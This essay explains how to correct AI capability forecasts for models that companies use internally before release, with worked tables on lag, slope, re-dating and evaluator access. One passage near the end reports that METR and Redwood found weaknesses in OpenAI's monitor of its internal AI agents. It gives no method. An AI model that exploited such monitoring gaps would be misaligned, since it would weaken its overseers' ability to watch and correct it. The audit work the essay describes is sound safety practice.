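Data from the internal models didn't completely rule out a jump. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview fits well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its earlier value. With an earlier slope of about 15 points per year, progress would now be 25 points per year rather than 29. On this reading, Anthropic got a one-time gain from training a larger model and a smaller, lasting gain from somewhere else, much like the jump and steeper trend that Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

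The public saw the bend in the trend late. Staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before outsiders saw its scores, and more than three months before ordinary customers got a comparable model. A year after the bend, this delay makes little difference to the measured slope.

The second bend looks smaller for the industry as a whole. METR's ratio of 1.4 with all developers is what we would expect if OpenAI had already sped up in 2024. In that case, the industry's earlier slope was steeper than Anthropic's, so Anthropic's new pace was less of a change from it. nostalgebraist makes the related point that if the industry had doubled its speed in 2024 and again in 2025, it would now be moving four times as fast, but each company sped up only once. An outsider watching the industry's best model would have underestimated the change at Anthropic even if every company had released its models immediately.

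The public and internal measurements share a limitation. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and math, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Abilities that are harder to grade may have improved more slowly in both released and unreleased models.

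## How to correct a forecast for models the public cannot see

If a public trend line has the right slope but is too low, every date forecast by extending it to a threshold will be late by the same number of months. The error from a wrong slope grows with the distance to the threshold.

### How far each error moves a date

Suppose the best public time horizon doubles every four months and the threshold is eight doublings away. The forecast is then 32 months. If companies are three months ahead internally, one of them reaches the threshold in 29 months. If instead the true doubling time is three months, one of them reaches it in 24 months.

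| Doublings to the threshold | Uncorrected forecast | With a 3-month lag | With a doubling time of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 8 | 32 months | 29 months | 24 months |
| 12 | 48 months | 45 months | 36 months |

In this example, the lag matters more than the slope only for thresholds less than a year away. Eight doublings from 16 hours, the longest horizon METR's tasks can reliably measure, give about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time human work.

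Real changes in slope have been larger than 25%. Anthropic estimates that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to roughly four. At seven months per doubling, the same threshold would be 56 months away instead of 32. The longest release delay anyone has suggested for a leading model is ten months, for o1, which is less than half of that 24-month difference.

Correcting for the lag can do little to improve a forecast, as one that went wrong within weeks shows. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting on 14 January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The best measured model then had a time horizon of about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she guessed higher in case progress had sped up. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12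 hours. If Cotra had assumed that companies were six weeks ahead, with a doubling time of six months, her starting point would have risen only from 5 hours to 6. Part of the miss may be measurement error, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

A larger revision came in November 2026 from the AI Futures Project, which had published the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts when a company will have AI researchers so good that it would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August the most bullish member of the group gave this a 50% chance before 2029. By November all of them thought it likely in 2027, and the biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. METR's chart also showed an unreleased model about seven weeks ahead of the released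 ones, but correcting only for that lead would have moved the forecast by about seven weeks.

The forecast also depends on how the slope changes from here. When Lifland and colleagues extended the recent pace without further acceleration, they got July or September 2027. Their full model, in which AI keeps speeding up research, gave February 2027, and a later date when they assumed that the speed-up had been only 1.2-fold in May. Extrapolating what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but correcting past release dates cannot settle which of these forecasts is right.

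### The company's date and the public's date

The gap between when a company has a capability and when the public gets it is the release delay at that future time, which may differ from today's. The internal date is the relevant one for predicting when AI will speed up the company's research, while the public date is usually the one for predicting when customers or criminals will have the same tool.

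The uncorrected public trend is often the better guide to when a capability will reach the public. Even if the lag between development and release has been growing, future releases will stay on that trend as long as the lag keeps growing at the same rate.

The two dates can be far apart when the threshold moves. FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* separately forecasts when any Gemini model will first top Artificial Analysis's index and when a generally available Google model will. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October 2026, while its release was still restricted. Google opened Carbon to everyone 13 days later, but FutureSearch still expects a generally available Google model to take first place only around June 2027, presumably because Anthropic had retaken the lead before Carbon's general release. If the threshold had been a fixed score, the two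 dates would have been 13 days apart.

Forecasting when a particular model will launch is harder than extending a trend. In June, FutureSearch expected Gemini 3.5 Pro around 1 July, with an 80% interval ending on 6 August. On 5 August, Google still hadn't released it. FutureSearch then forecast Gemini 4 for June 2027, reasoning that pretraining had started only in late July, later training would take months and a 30-day federal review would follow. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, eight months before the forecast date and five months before the start of the forecast's interval.

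### Putting bounds on the slope

Without exact dates of first internal use, a forecaster can still work out how wrong the slope could be:

1. Decide whether the forecast is for a company or for the public, and choose a trend to match.
2. Set a lowest and a highest plausible lag for the start of the window, and do the same for the end.
3. Divide the public gain by the length of the window minus the change in the lag, using the largest plausible decrease and then the largest plausible increase.
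4. For each slope, divide the distance from today's public frontier to the threshold by the slope. Subtract today's lag to get the internal date. For the public date, add the lag expected when the company reaches the threshold.
5. Report the whole range next to the uncorrected forecast.

The choice of trend in step 1 matters because an industry total can speed up when no company does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share grew, annual growth in the total rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in 2026. Forecasts based on the total would have been too low for Anthropic at first and would now be too high for OpenAI.

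Suppose the public frontier gained 30 points in 24 months, an apparent slope of 1.25 points per month. The lag was somewhere between one month and seven at each end of the window, so it changed by anything from −6 to +6 months. The internal slope is then between 30/30 = 1.0 and 30/18 = 1.67 points per month. The table gives the dates for a threshold 30 points above today's best public model, assuming that the lag stops changing now:

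| Lag at start and end | Internal slope (points per month) | A company gets there in | The public gets there in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 months | 1.00 | 29 months | 30 months |
| 1 and 1 months | 1.25 | 23 months | 24 months |
| 7 and 7 months | 1.25 | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 and 7 months | 1.67 | 11 months | 18 months |

The uncorrected forecast is 24 months. In the last row, a company reaches the forecast capability 13 months sooner, six because the true slope is steeper and seven because the internal frontier is already that far ahead. A lag that has grown a lot is also long today, so both corrections shorten the forecast. In the first row, they partly cancel each other.

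These are outer limits, and the truth is probably nearer the middle. If every lag from one to seven months is equally likely at each end of the window, and the two lags are independent, there is a 50% chance that the slope is between 1.16 and 1.35 points per month. A longer window also narrows the outer limits. For a gain of 60 points in 48 months, the same range of lags gives a slope between 1.11 and 1.43, but the window may then include years when progress really was slower.

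The same steps work on actual scores. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The public slope is therefore 24 points in 15 months, or 1.6 per month. If the lag was one to four months for each model, the internal slope is between 1.33 and 2.0 points per month. A company would then have a model another 24 points better, at 198, between July 2027 and April 2028. The public would have one between November 2027 and May 2028 if the lag doesn't change. Extending the public trend line gives a public release in February 2028.

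This range accounts only for wrong dates, not for errors in the scores or any change in the pace of progress after November 2026. A single headline number can leave out much of that uncertainty. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Doubling the pace shortens a 24-month forecast to 12 months, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times shortens it to anywhere between about 18 months and 8.

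### Re-dating models by first internal use

An analyst who knows when a company's staff began using each model can plot the model at that date instead of its release date. This removes the delay between internal use and release, but the chart still leaves out models that the company is using and hasn't released. Many of these are recent, so the end of the curve is the least reliable part.

Suppose a company's staff get a new large model every two months, each 2 points better than the last, along with a small version that is 3 points weaker. The company releases small models after one month and large ones after five. In month 12, an analyst re-dates everything released so far:

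| Month of first use | Large model | Small model | Record on the re-dated chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 147 | 150 |
| 2 | 152 | 149 | 152 |
| 4 | 154 | 151 | 154 |
| 6 | 156 | 153 | 156 |
| 8 | 158 (unreleased) | 155 | None |
| 10 | 160 (unreleased) | 157 | 157 |

The company improves by a steady 1 point per month, but a least-squares line through the five records rises only 0.72 points per month, and progress seems to slow down after month 6. The analyst can avoid this error by dropping every model that came into use within the last five months, because five months is the longest delay. The four remaining records give the correct slope. The corrected chart then omits those five months, so re-dating improves the record of the past but does not reveal a speed-up any sooner.

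Slow testing can leave further gaps at the end of the chart. METR warns that it may not have a time-horizon measurement for a while after a model's release and that it skips some releases. An analyst should therefore add the usual testing time to the cutoff.

Few internal dates are available for re-dating models. A chart of code output in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks the dates of eight products, but it marks internal access separately from release only for Claude Mythos Preview. A date can also belong to the wrong model. FutureSearch says that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-6 on 24 March 2026 but reportedly released the gains as GPT-5.5 and restarted GPT-6 on a bigger foundation. If so, an analyst who moved GPT-6 Astra's score back to March would be using a different model's date, and would credit OpenAI with that capability more than five months before Astra's release.

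### Jumps after a long gap

If a company improves steadily and always waits the same amount of time before releasing a model, each jump in score should be proportional to the time since the last one. At 14 points per year, a new record after six months should be about 7 points higher. If it is 10.5 points higher, the company may have held this model for three months less than the previous one, or it may have progressed faster. A larger jump can also occur when a rival with a shorter delay takes the lead.

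Later releases help distinguish these explanations. If only the delay changed, new models' scores keep rising by 14 points per year from the higher level. If the pace doubled, their lead over that line grows by more than a point each month. With an error of about 2 points in each score, the difference would take roughly four months to become clear.

Telling a jump from a change in slope can take longer in practice. After Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that progress could slow again if the jump came from the model's unusual size. It also said that Anthropic might tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks, which would inflate the jump. Seven months later, dprkay could still fit the data with a jump and a smaller increase in slope.

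If a rival catches up and the leader's next release is only an ordinary improvement, the leader probably had no large hidden lead, unless it is still holding back its best model.

### Results from unreleased models

When a company publishes something that no public model could have produced, outsiders learn that the internal frontier is ahead in at least one field. OpenAI did this when it published Astra's mathematical proofs 33 days before releasing the model. Those 33 days can serve as the minimum lag for early September 2026 in the bounding procedure.

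The announcement provides neither a highest value nor a slope, because a mathematical proof has no score on a capability index. A company may also use far more computing power on one famous problem than any customer would.

Counting discoveries over time could reveal a change of pace that release dates do not show, because the count includes the work of unreleased models as soon as someone publishes it. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in mathematics, cybersecurity and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. But companies choose what to publish and when, so a burst of results may come from saving them up for a launch, and a quiet period is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

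### Evaluators with inside access

Outside evaluators can measure the internal slope directly if a company shows them scores and dates for its unreleased models. METR published its assessment a week after finishing its work at Anthropic, so the public saw a score for Model 4 while it was still unreleased. No other check has given outsiders scores this recent.

Other findings took longer to come out. METR's assessment of the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May. With delays this long, a model may be released before the evaluator's report on it.

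The published version of METR's report may also omit the evidence most useful to a forecaster. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results, but Bot Mutiny notes that the report contains none of them. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should want to see the full report.

Evaluators also depend on the company for access. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety when the work was already midway through. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

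Access to a lab doesn't always produce data on capability trends. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found several, and that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production systems. That work concerned security, so it doesn't help estimate the slope of the capability trend for OpenAI's unreleased models.

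Regular disclosure would help forecasters more than occasional visits. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report benchmark scores for their internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also want companies to disclose what share of their internal AI use runs on these models. To protect trade secrets, a company could give sensitive details to regulators or auditors first and publish them after a short delay.

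If companies reported each new model as soon as staff began using it, outsiders would have both the score and the date they need. Based on Epoch AI's simulations, the public could then notice a doubling of the pace two to three months after it began inside a company. Charnock and colleagues suggest using RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and programming, for these reports, but warn that both may soon be too easy for the best models. Scores would then level off even if the models kept improving.
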